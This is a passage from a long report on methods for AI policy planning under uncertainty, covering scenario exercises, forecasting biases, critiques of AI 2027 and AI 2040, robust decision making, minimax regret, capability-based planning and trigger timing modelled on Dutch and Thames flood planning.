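In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between strategies that ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. The share of choices for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for a much more flexible one rose from 12% to 23%. Planners who want an adaptable policy would welcome that shift, but the workshops had no control groups. The questionnaire also told the experts which options were more flexible, so some may have given the answer that the exercise seemed to favour.

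A laboratory study, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, comes closer to testing whether flexibility helps. Players ran a simulated business in which they could succeed only by changing strategy. Those who analysed several scenarios were more willing to abandon an approach that had stopped working, though the effect depended on their earlier performance.

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that they ran an experiment similar to Schoemaker's and did not find his effect. They count the transport workshops as another failure to find it, although those measured confidence in a recommendation, not the width of a range. They also note that experiments in this field are extremely rare, while practitioners have at least 23 ways of building scenarios.

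Much of the remaining evidence in Gökmen's review comes from asking participants whether they now think differently. They often say yes, and the changes they report are small to medium. In one study, participants felt they understood the problem better, but tests before and after found no significant improvement in their shared understanding. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that scenarios counter bias as mixed, which seems fair. Scenarios do change people's minds and may make people more flexible, but there is little sign that they make forecasts more accurate.

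### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, found that scenarios could make judgement worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts on Canada and Japan for the probabilities of several possible futures, before and after they worked through scenarios. Afterwards the experts gave higher probabilities to many of the futures, and the total came to well over 100%, even though only one of the futures could happen.

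The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea. Foxes usually forecast better, but they are also more willing to take unfamiliar possibilities seriously, and the exercise gave them a series of them.

In this invented example, an analyst's probabilities end up adding to more than 100%. The analyst first gives a 20% chance that the leading countries will sign a treaty on AI by 2030 and an 80% chance that they won't. The analyst then reads about three ways a treaty could come about: after an accident, after an election and after a trade deal. Each sounds reasonable, so the analyst gives each one 12%, which raises the chance of a treaty to 36%. The analyst next reads about four ways the talks could fail and gives each one 25%, which brings the chance of no treaty to 100% and the total to 136%.

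Details have a similar effect within a single story. At a conference in 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second scenario can't be likelier, because it requires both the suspension and the invasion. Yet the typical estimate for it was 0.47%, more than three times the 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

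The correct calculation multiplies the probability of each step, given that all the earlier steps have happened:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

If each step in a ten-step story has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who considers the steps one at a time may not notice that the whole story is unlikely, because each step is likely.

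Critics of long stories can misuse this formula. Each 80% has to be the chance of a step *given* the earlier ones. Suppose each of the ten steps has an 80% chance on its own, but a single breakthrough would cause all ten and nothing else would cause any of them. Then the whole story has an 80% chance, and a critic who multiplied the ten figures would underestimate it by a factor of more than seven.

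Schoemaker thought scenarios worked because of the conjunction fallacy. A vivid story raises the probability people give to an outcome they had neglected, which offsets their overconfidence in the outcome they expect. The same effect could therefore explain both Tetlock's findings and Schoemaker's, if their participants started with different probabilities. A story helps a minister who has never considered an AI-driven collapse in tax revenue if it raises their estimate from zero to a realistic 10%, but it misleads an adviser who already thought 10% and comes away thinking 30%. Organisers can't tell which they have done unless they ask participants for their probabilities beforehand.

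### *AI 2027* as a prediction

The best-known storyline about AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the writer Scott Alexander published in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and published separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI systems' goals and security to support the story.

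In the story, a fictional American company automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. There are two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AI kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down in time to keep control of its systems, which leaves a very small group of people with enormous power. The story reached readers whom few forecasts reach, including the American vice-president, JD Vance, who said in an interview that he had read it.

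The title misled many readers. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were somewhat later because the many possible years after 2027 together outweighed it. A story has to be set on some date, and readers remember a date in the title more easily than a probability distribution in a supplement.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs under the name titotal published a long critique of the timeline model. The model extended the trend in time horizons. In a large share of its simulated runs, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, then the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

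d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10d

With a first doubling of six months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 60 months, whether it starts at a minute or a day. Titotal objected that the assumption behind this result largely decided the answer in advance, fitted the historical data poorly, and had too little argument to support it. Titotal also found places where the code did not match the written description.

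Lifland accepted some of these points and corrected the model. But the authors defended an accelerating curve, arguing that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. A system that could do everything a person can do would also have no limit on its time horizon, so the curve must bend upwards somewhere if AI ever gets that far. That is a good argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't justify choosing 10%, and the date depends heavily on that figure.

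The authors' forecast dates for AGI first moved later and then earlier. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at publication and about 2030 by November 2025. When the authors graded the story's account of 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the pace it described. Kokotajlo's dates began to move earlier in early 2026.

*AI 2027* tells a story precise enough to grade, and its authors deserve credit for that and for then grading it. The revisions suggest that a planner should use the order of events in such a story but not the dates. In *AI 2027*, for instance, the company uses its best systems internally for months before outsiders learn what they can do. Officials can test their reporting rules against that delay, whatever year it happens.

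### *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation

In July 2026, most of the same team published a storyline with a different purpose. *AI 2040*, the post that announced it, describes it as their view of what should happen, not what will (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030.

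The change of purpose affects how readers should judge the document. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* recommends the agreement without expecting governments to sign it, and predicts roughly what would happen if they did. Anyone could check *AI 2027*'s claims about 2025 in 2026, but if governments never sign the agreement, nobody will be able to check most of *Plan A*'s predictions.

Its authors defend the format by arguing that anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, a test they call *scenario scrutiny*. They think most AI policy proposals would fail because the writer would keep running into steps that are hard to explain or side effects the proposal ignored. They suggest that people seldom try it because advocates don't want to discover problems with their own plans, and working through a rival's plan takes a lot of effort for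 little gain in the argument.

The format did produce useful criticism. One reader, Tóth Csaba, commented under the launch post that the story seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI the way the AI safety community does, as a race to superintelligence that is inseparable from relations with China. Tóth also asked why the government in the story never takes over the AI companies, given that it would have the legal means and strong political motives. A short policy paper recommending "an international agreement" would probably not have drawn either objection, because it would not have needed to specify who was in office or what they believed.

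Plans, like stories, become less likely to come true as steps are added. If a plan needs six things to go right, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have gone right, it succeeds 26% of the time. That would be a serious objection to a forecast, but a plan only has to do better than the alternatives, so the reader also needs to know what happens in the other 74% of cases. *Plan A* compares its course with four others that the United States might take, but the same authors wrote all five and favour one of them.

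Sincere people can still write biased scenarios. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates were given a realistic but slanted picture of the business environment before a workshop. The slant greatly changed the scenarios they then wrote. Scenarios would test a plan harder if people who dislike it wrote the story of how it fails.

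### What a game can show

In a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of ministers, officials or company heads and decide what to do as a crisis develops. Because they have to give the orders, they must consider who has the authority to act, which someone reading a storyline can overlook.

RAND has used this format for AI in a series called Infinite Potential. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026) draws together 26 games about economic and social disruption that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players from government, business and civil society warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The report's main conclusion is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government currently has. It also lists the capabilities and ready-made plans that players thought they would need before such a crisis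 began.

The organisers wrote the economic crisis into the game, so the players' alarm about lost jobs is poor evidence that AI will displace people that quickly. Twenty-six games with the same premise are little better evidence than one. But if the player responsible for unemployment benefits looks for a way to pay millions of new claimants within weeks and there isn't one, the game has exposed a gap that exists today. Officials can confirm this by reading the law and asking the agency how many claims it can process.

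Intelligence Rising, an older game, is about competition to build advanced AI. Teams play governments and AI companies over several rounds, choosing what to research and whether to cooperate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. In these games, races between teams tended to destabilise the game world. Players often reached international agreements, which often came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

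These are the impressions of facilitators who knew what the game was meant to teach. Still, if intelligent people who want an agreement to last keep finding ways around it, negotiators drafting a real one can look for the same loopholes.

Games can't show how likely an outcome is in the real world, because their results depend on the rules. The designers decide how hard it is to make AI safe, how many rounds there are and what each team knows. If 35 of the 43 games had ended in catastrophe, making safety research slightly easier might have halved that 81% rate. Playing more games would give a more precise estimate of how the game tends to end, but it wouldn't correct any error in its design.

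Exercises and storylines can also influence each other. The AI Futures Project used tabletop exercises in preparing both *AI 2027* and *Plan A*. If a later exercise starts from one of those stories, its players may mistake the assumptions of the earlier exercises for new findings.

Exercises may have a simpler benefit, unrelated to forecasting. Gökmen's review found good evidence that participants in scenario workshops became more willing to collaborate. Some exchanged ideas and organised events together afterwards, though others lost touch, and in one study people who already knew each other gained little. In a fast-moving emergency, it would help if an official at the labour ministry already knew whom to call at the AI Security Institute.

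### Joining stories to forecasts

Scenarios help people imagine a future but don't show how likely it is, while forecasting questions produce probabilities that others can score but often concern things too small to matter. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining the two. An organisation first writes scenarios that differ in important ways, then derives from each a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would show whether events are moving towards that scenario. Forecasters put probabilities on the questions, and planners revise their view of the scenarios as the answers come in.

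The following example, with invented numbers, shows how one question can help. A department gives a 30% chance to a future in which AI quickly replaces office workers. It asks whether the number of entry-level office jobs will fall by a tenth within 18 months. It thinks this has a 60% chance if that future is on its way and a 20% chance otherwise. The overall chance of a yes is therefore

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32

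A yes raises the probability of the fast future to 0.18 / 0.32, or 56%, and a no lowers it to 0.12 / 0.68, or 18%. On average, the answer moves the department's estimate by about 17 percentage points. If a yes were equally likely whether or not the fast future was coming, the answer would not change the estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the long debate between specialists and generalist forecasters about extinction, has developed a way to find questions whose answers would change people's estimates of AI risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), its researchers asked 21 AI experts and three highly accurate generalist forecasters which events in the coming years would most change their view, and how likely catastrophe would be with and without each event. The resulting tree resembles a storyline with a probability at every fork. It includes the branches that a storyline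 leaves out and shows how much each added step lowers the probability of the whole path.

The interviews produced 75 questions. To test some of them, eight skilled forecasters estimated how far each answer would shift their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Among questions due to resolve in 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

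Popular questions are an easy standard to beat, since the people who posted them were mostly not trying to learn about extinction. The test also had only eight forecasters. More seriously, it measured how much the forecasters *expected* to change their minds. If they are wrong about which events lead to catastrophe, the answer to a question can shift their forecasts far in the wrong direction, and nobody will be able to check a forecast for 2100 in time to correct them.

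The result supports the claim that careful interviews produce better questions, but testing whether those questions improve an organisation's decisions needs a different experiment. RAND's games would be a convenient place to run one. Before each game, the organisers could ask every player for probabilities on 20 questions that will resolve within a year. They could then have a randomly chosen half play immediately, and ask everyone the same questions again before the other half play. After a year, they could compare the scores. If playing led people to give every dramatic event a higher probability, whether or not it happened, they would have repeated the mistake that Tetlock found.

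## How can a policy be tested against many futures?

British officials ran emergency exercises for years before 2020, and many people thought the UK was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. In *Module 1 report*, the Covid-19 public inquiry's first report, Hallett (2024) concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Officials virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived, and they had no test, trace and isolate system that they could expand quickly. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024), Hallett said the strategy "was never in fact properly tested".

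Officials had reason to fear influenza, which topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that they did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Testing people for infection matters more with such a virus, because carriers who feel well don't know to stay at home. A planner who had tried the strategy against several imaginary viruses might have noticed that it lacked a testing system, without predicting a coronavirus. Someone would still have had to think of symptomless spread, which is easier with hindsight.

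### Robust decision making

A *robust policy* performs acceptably across many futures, though it may not be the best policy in any of them. Lempert and colleagues' robust decision making is a systematic way to look for such a policy.

1. Analysts and decision-makers agree on the options, the uncertainties they can't control, the goals, and a model that links actions to results.
2. A computer runs every option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different values for the uncertainties.
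3. The analysts search the results for the conditions under which an option misses its goals.
4. They revise the option to deal with those conditions, often by adding a signpost and a prepared response, and run it again.

Robalino and Lempert published an early example in 2000. They compared four climate policies: doing nothing, a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a tax and subsidies together. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how fast new technology becomes cheaper as more firms adopt it. They kept only the combinations that reproduced the previous 50 years of economic growth and energy use. From the vast number that remained, they picked 1,611 futures that were as different from each other as possible. Mid-century emissions varied up to tenfold across these futures.

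Doing nothing and subsidies alone consistently performed worse than a tax alone or a tax combined with subsidies. The tax alone was best if clean technology spread easily and climate damage was small. Otherwise the combination was best, and where it came second, it did only slightly worse than the tax. Robalino and Lempert then used a computer to search for futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

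Analysts working on the Colorado River for the US government and seven states found another way to build a robust plan. They calculated the best set of actions for each of many futures. The plan began with the actions that appeared in most of these sets and postponed the others until they were needed.

### Regret

*Regret* is the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have achieved. If u(a, s) is the payoff from action *a* in future *s*, the regret is

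R(a, s) = max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s)

where *b* ranges over all the available actions. The *minimax-regret rule* selects the action whose largest regret is smallest:

choose a to minimise [ max over s of R(a, s) ]

Neither formula uses probabilities. In the following invented example, a government can wait, build its capacity to test AI systems and respond to emergencies, or impose strict controls now. The table shows the payoff from each option in three futures, with the regret in brackets.

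| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 4 (4) | −40 (45) | 45 |
| Build capacity | 8 (2) | 8 (0) | −10 (15) | 15 |
| Strict controls now | −10 (20) | 0 (8) | 5 (0) | 20 |

If AI takes off, strict controls do best, with a payoff of 5. Waiting has a payoff of −40, so its regret is 45. Building capacity has a maximum regret of 15, the lowest of any option, so the rule selects it.

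An older rule, max-min, compares only the worst payoff of each option. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the models used in climate economics, describes max-min decisions as "often too conservative". Here, max-min ranks building capacity and strict controls equally, because the worst payoff of each is −10.

It is useful to compare the minimax choice with what a forecaster would recommend. Suppose take-off has probability *p* and slow progress has the remaining 1 − *p*. The expected payoffs are then

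- wait: 10 − 50p
- build capacity: 8 − 18p
- strict controls: −10 + 15p

Building capacity beats waiting if *p* is above 1/16, or about 6%, and beats strict controls if *p* is below 6/11, or about 55%. Giving some probability to continued progress widens this range, because building capacity is the best option in that future. A minister who puts the chance of take-off at 10% and another who puts it at 50% could therefore agree to build capacity.

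### When the payoffs are guesses

The result is less secure than it looks in the table. If the payoff of strict controls in a slow future were −3 instead of −10, their largest regret would fall to 13, which is below 15, and the rule would select them. The choice switches at −5, and nobody can estimate the payoff that precisely.

The new payoff reverses the choice under the minimax rule, but it changes the expected-value comparison less. Building capacity still has a higher expected value than strict controls as long as take-off is less than about 42% likely, so a government that put the chance at 20% would choose capacity with either the old or the new payoff.

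An option that nobody would choose can also change the minimax result. Suppose a worldwide ban on large training runs, with payoffs of −30, −10 and 12, is added to the original table. Its largest regret is 40, so it is not selected. But the ban raises the best available payoff in a take-off from 5 to 12, which increases the regret of building capacity there to 22. The largest regret for strict controls is still 20, so they now rank above building capacity, although the payoffs of both policies are unchanged.

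Analysts therefore often use a looser test, counting the futures in which an option's regret stays within an acceptable limit. With a limit of 15, building capacity passes in all three futures and each of the other options passes in two. With a limit of 10, every option passes in two.

Officials can use an invented payoff table to find which numbers are worth debating, but not to choose a policy. In this example, they need to judge whether the loss from strict controls in a slow future would be more or less than 5. They don't need an exact payoff for waiting in a future where AI takes off, because waiting would have the largest regret at any payoff below −15.

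### Finding the conditions for failure

A reader can see where each option fails in a table with nine payoffs, but not in the output of a thousand model runs. *Scenario discovery* is a computer search for the conditions under which a policy fails. It looks for a region of the possible futures, defined by limits on a few inputs, that contains most of the failures and little else. Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, give two measures of how well a region does this:

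- *coverage* is the share of all failures that fall inside the region;
- *density* is the share of runs inside the region that are failures.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plan to build testing capacity fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. The search finds that 180 runs combine very fast progress with slow recruitment of testers, and that the plan fails in 150 of them. The coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and the density is 150/180, or 83%. The officials know that recruitment deserves attention, but this combination doesn't explain the other 50 failures.

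They could loosen the limits to capture more of the failures. If the larger region contains 300 runs, 180 of them failures, coverage rises to 90% but density drops to 60%. Torres Lahoz and colleagues add a third criterion, how easy the region is to understand, which analysts usually judge by the number of conditions needed to describe it.

The most common search method begins with a box that contains every run. At each step the program cuts a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the box. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to free software for this work, demonstrates the method on 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest. The first box the search finds contains 45 runs, all of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 51%. However, describing that box requires limits on six inputs, which is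 too many for most ministers to remember.

Density is easy to misread as a probability. In the invented example, 83% is the share of failures among the runs the analysts chose. It would be the chance of failure under those conditions only if they had sampled futures in proportion to their likelihood, which they can't do under deep uncertainty.

Scenario discovery partly addresses the complaint that scenario builders decide the result by choosing the axes. The search produces the axes, which describe a particular policy's weaknesses. But the search can only use inputs that someone put into the model.

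### Testing a plan without a model

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed *assumption-based planning* in the early 1990s to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War. The only input it needs is a written plan. The planners list the assumptions, stated and unstated, that would make the plan fail if they were false, and pick out those that could prove false during the plan's lifetime. For each of these, they choose *shaping actions* to make the assumption more likely to hold, *hedging actions* to prepare for its failure, and *signposts* to warn that it is failing.

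A plan for a government testing unit might assume that developers will hand over new models before releasing them. A law requiring access would be a shaping action. The unit could hedge by learning to test models through the service that customers use. Late or incomplete submissions would be a signpost that the assumption was failing. British planners could have examined the influenza strategy the same way, by asking what would happen if people without symptoms spread the disease.

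### What would a government need to be able to do?

In *capability-based planning*, which defence and homeland security departments use, planners ask which abilities the government would need in each of many emergencies, then give priority to those useful in most of them. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for AI in a pilot they completed in August 2026.

The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI systems, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks or accidents, and AI-enabled cyberattacks or failures. Each class had three axes with two possible values each. For cyber threats, the axes were whether someone intended the harm, whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Three axes give 8 combinations per class, or 32 in total, though the paper also gives totals of 28 and 29 scenarios. When several scenarios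 fitted one combination, the team preferred the more severe.

The team described each government capability as a function applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. It listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice. For every scenario, the raters answered three yes-or-no questions about a capability:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
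- Is it necessary, meaning that nothing else could replace it?

They also scored its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3, then ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. The rule they call "no-regret" counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects. It does not measure regret as defined above. The other four rules each count only one kind of capability: those that are decisive, those with no downside beyond the money and effort they require, those without a substitute, and those without a substitute in the very worst scenarios.

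Two capabilities ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule: mobilising the institutions that would have to respond, and joint action with other countries. The exception was the rule that counted only decisive capabilities. Both were useful in almost every scenario but seldom decisive, with institutional mobilisation decisive in just 4%. Containing a deployed model was useful in fewer scenarios but decisive in 32%, the most of any capability.

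Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this pattern holds in a larger study, a government could act before deciding how much risk it will accept. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four rules that gave similar rankings all count a capability as soon as it is partly effective. The only rule with a stricter standard of effectiveness produced a different ranking. A fairer test would use rules that differ more, including one that accounts for the cost of building each capability.

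Some other findings are more relevant to budgeting. The raters thought a government would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. The gaps may be smaller for biological and cyber threats because health agencies and cybersecurity centres already exist.

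Responding to at least one loss-of-control scenario required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the whole response would succeed only 28% of the time. That would be a strong argument against building a few capabilities now and the rest later, but it depends on one or two people's opinion that none of the 12 could be replaced.

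Mengesha and colleagues call their assessments underpowered and consider the ranking tentative. They rated the capabilities themselves instead of recruiting a panel of experts. Rating 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would take 1,820 five-part assessments, even with only one rater for each. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, and they cover which capabilities it should have but not when it should start building them.

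They propose two early measures that need little extra money. Governments can name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and check whether officials have working contacts with developers and foreign regulators. Both seem worth doing even if the pilot's ranking is wrong.

### Why nobody has run the full version for AI

No one appears to have completed a full quantitative study of this kind for advanced AI, one that runs a model through thousands of futures and searches for the conditions under which a policy fails. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, an online proposal to start such work, reports finding none. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making to AI developers and regulators but includes no modeling.

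The main obstacle is specifying u(a, s), which has to give a result for every policy in every future. Robalino and Lempert could discard versions of their model that failed to reproduce 50 years of history. There is no comparable record of transformative AI, or of governments trying to control it. People disagree about even the direction of some effects. Strict controls in one country might give safety researchers more time, or they might let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead.

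*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, comes closest on the economic side. It relates the share of tasks that AI can do to the computing power behind the best system, adjusted for better algorithms. Automation starts at one level of computing power and is complete at a higher level, T. Among other inputs, users can vary the gap between these levels, measured in powers of ten. For example, when computing power reaches one hundredth of T, AI can do half of the tasks that were not automated at the start if the gap is four powers of ten, but is only about to begin on them if the gap is two.

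Running the model with many such values would show a finance ministry how its revenue might change. But GATE assumes that a single planner divides up computing power for the good of a typical household, so it is a poor test of whether a regulator would catch a danger that a company had missed or hidden.

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (2026) includes politics through a feedback loop in which advances in AI cause harm, harm causes public anger, and anger leads to regulation that slows further advances. The paper calls the end result of such modelling "somewhat arbitrary", and the modellers have not yet tested how far their outputs depend on the inputs. They also revise the model's logic whenever an outcome seems implausible. This may help them clarify their own beliefs, but a stress test has to be able to produce results that its builders didn't expect.

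*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes another approach, which uses generative AI to do analysis that would otherwise cost too much. This addresses the expense, but there is still no record to check the results against.

Models can be useful without making predictions. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged their combat-modelling colleagues to forecast the war. The modellers declined because they thought their simulations provided insight rather than predictions. Robust decision making grew out of arguments like this one. Its developers hold that an unreliable model can still show which assumptions would make one option better than another.

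Researchers can also run several rival models and treat the choice between them as another uncertainty. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a climate study, assembled 100 model structures from published work, calculated candidate policies from them, and selected the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all 100. AI researchers don't yet have a comparable stock of models that link policies to outcomes. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent teams challenge the core assumptions of the influential models that do exist, as researchers already do in climate science and economics.

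A narrower study would be easier. A government could model how many testers it would need if developers released AI systems faster or slower, or how quickly a benefits agency could process a surge of claims. Officials already know a good deal about hiring and claims, so they could check those parts of the model against real data.

### Are the probabilities only hidden?

Forecasters object that choosing scenarios already assigns probabilities to them. The objection applies to these methods too, and it is plainly true of any method that counts futures. If a library contains eight futures with slow or continued progress and two with a take-off, the policy of waiting in the table above keeps its regret below 5 in 80% of them. Swapping those two counts lowers the share to 20%, even though nothing about AI has changed.

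This problem has already affected real plans. The US government derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues cite this as a warning. They concede that although they assign no weights to the scenarios in their own library, the mix still acts as a hidden weighting. Most scenarios in their library also imply a world closer to the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario than to its Slow Burn scenario.

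Minimax regret depends on which futures a library contains, but not on how many similar versions of each it includes. If an adviser removes slow progress from the original table as no longer plausible, the largest regret stays at 15 for building capacity but drops to 8 for strict controls, which now win. If the adviser removes take-off instead, building capacity wins with a largest regret of 2. Analysts who leave out a future should therefore explain why.

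The objection is weaker if analysts bring the probabilities back at the end, as Robalino and Lempert did. They charted the beliefs under which a tax alone would be better and those under which the combination would be, and left readers to find their own beliefs on the chart. Readers can use the range from 6% to 55% in the invented example the same way. An opponent of building capacity has to argue that the chance of take-off lies outside that range, or that one of the payoffs is wrong.

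## How early must a trigger be set to leave time to act?

A government that postpones an action until it is needed has to decide when to start. If the action takes years, the government has to start before the existing arrangements fail. Water engineers faced this problem long before AI planners did, and Dutch researchers developed two methods for dealing with it.

### Finding the point where a policy fails

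Studies of climate change usually begin with scenarios of the future climate and work out the consequences. Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010), in *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, instead asked how much change Dutch water policies could withstand and when that much change might arrive. An *adaptation tipping point* is the amount of change at which a policy can no longer meet its objectives.

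Suppose a hypothetical dike gives enough protection until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. That tipping point is 100 years away if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, and 50 years away if it rises 10 millimetres a year. Engineers who disagree about climate projections can still agree on the 50 centimetres, and a new projection changes only the date. The method also shows which policy is likely to fail first. Kwadijk and colleagues found that in the west of the Netherlands, climate change was more likely to threaten the supply of fresh water than to cause flooding.

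In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) built a planning method around such points. Planners work out where each policy would fail and which others could replace it. They often draw the result as a metro map, with a line for each policy, a terminus where it stops working, and stations where planners can switch to another policy. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) explain in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* that the finished strategy consists of initial actions, long-term options, and signals for when to take up an option or reconsider.

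*Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, a guide to climate adaptation, maps three responses to sea-level rise: raising the dikes, broadening them or retreating from the coast. Each works over its own range of sea-level rise. Planners can also postpone a tipping point with a cheaper measure, which gives them time to learn more before they commit to an expensive one. Or they can change the objective, for instance by accepting that some farmland will flood more often.

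### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

Engineers designed the Thames Barrier, the row of gates that protects London from storm tides, to last 60 years, using climate assumptions from the early 1970s. A major change to the defences would take 20 to 30 years, according to a case study by the German development agency GIZ (2024), so planners began work on a long-term strategy in 2003.

The planners considered four main options: improving the barrier, adding places to store floodwater, building a new barrier, or building one with locks so that boats could pass while the gates were closed. The plan also includes raising the defences downstream, at first by 0.3 or 0.6 metres depending on the location. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the threshold for this work as the point when the water level with a 0.1% chance of being exceeded in any year at Southend-on-Sea reaches 5.24 metres above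 the national reference height.

Nobody has a thousand years of tide records, so statisticians have to estimate that level, but they estimate it in metres, from gauges that anyone can check. The record is also long enough to show changes in how fast the sea is rising. *Taking an adaptive approach*, from the Environment Agency, England's flood authority, reports that the estuary's sea level rose over the past century and has risen faster in recent decades.

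Sea level is one of ten indicators that the Environment Agency reviews. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the first full update of the plan, which brought two deadlines forward. London must now adapt the defences upstream of the barrier by 2050, 15 years earlier than before. The government must choose a long-term replacement or upgrade for the barrier by 2040 instead of 2050, and every option stays open until then.

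In the news feature *Before the flood*, a spokesperson for the agency says that a decision by 2040 would allow an upgraded or new barrier to be working 30 years later, by 2070. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke points out in the same feature that the existing barrier came 31 years after the 1953 flood. Another expert is fairly confident that the existing barrier can last until 2050 or 2060 if its operators stop closing it for river floods, forecast tides more accurately and eventually raise London's defences. If it lasted only that long, London would lack an adequate barrier for at least ten years.

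So the planners' deadline moved by a decade even though the threshold was well measured. They learned this roughly 17 years before the new deadline, and AI planners are unlikely to have that much time.

### A trigger for an indicator that doubles

The *lead time* is the time needed to detect a change, decide on a response and carry it out. If the sea rises at a steady rate, planners can find the trigger by subtracting the rise expected during the lead time from the threshold. At 8 millimetres a year, the sea rises 24 centimetres over a lead time of 30 years, so for a threshold of 50 centimetres the trigger is 50 − 24 = 26 centimetres.

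Some measures of AI capability have grown by doubling instead. If an indicator stands at T today and doubles every *d* months, it will reach T × 2^(L/d) after a lead time of L months. That figure must not exceed the threshold X, so the latest safe trigger is

T = X × 2^(−L/d)

Developers mostly describe their capability thresholds in words, so this example uses an invented numerical one. Suppose existing safeguards stop being enough when AI reaches a time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. Suppose also that a government needs 12 months to respond and, for now, that it learns of each advance immediately. The trigger should then be set at about 49 hours if the time horizon doubles every 7 months, or at 20 hours if it doubles every 4 months.

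A planner who assumes 7 months when the truth is 4 will wait until 49 hours and then have less than 7 months left. In general,

time left = L × (true doubling time / assumed doubling time)

which here is 12 × 4/7, or 6.9 months. The threshold does not appear in this formula, so placing it higher would not help.

An error in the rate of sea-level rise has the same effect. If the sea rose 10 millimetres a year instead of 8, planners who started at 26 centimetres would have 24 years instead of 30. A wrong rate is therefore no more harmful under exponential growth than under steady growth. The Thames planners have the advantage because they know their rate much better.

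### What METR's time horizon measures

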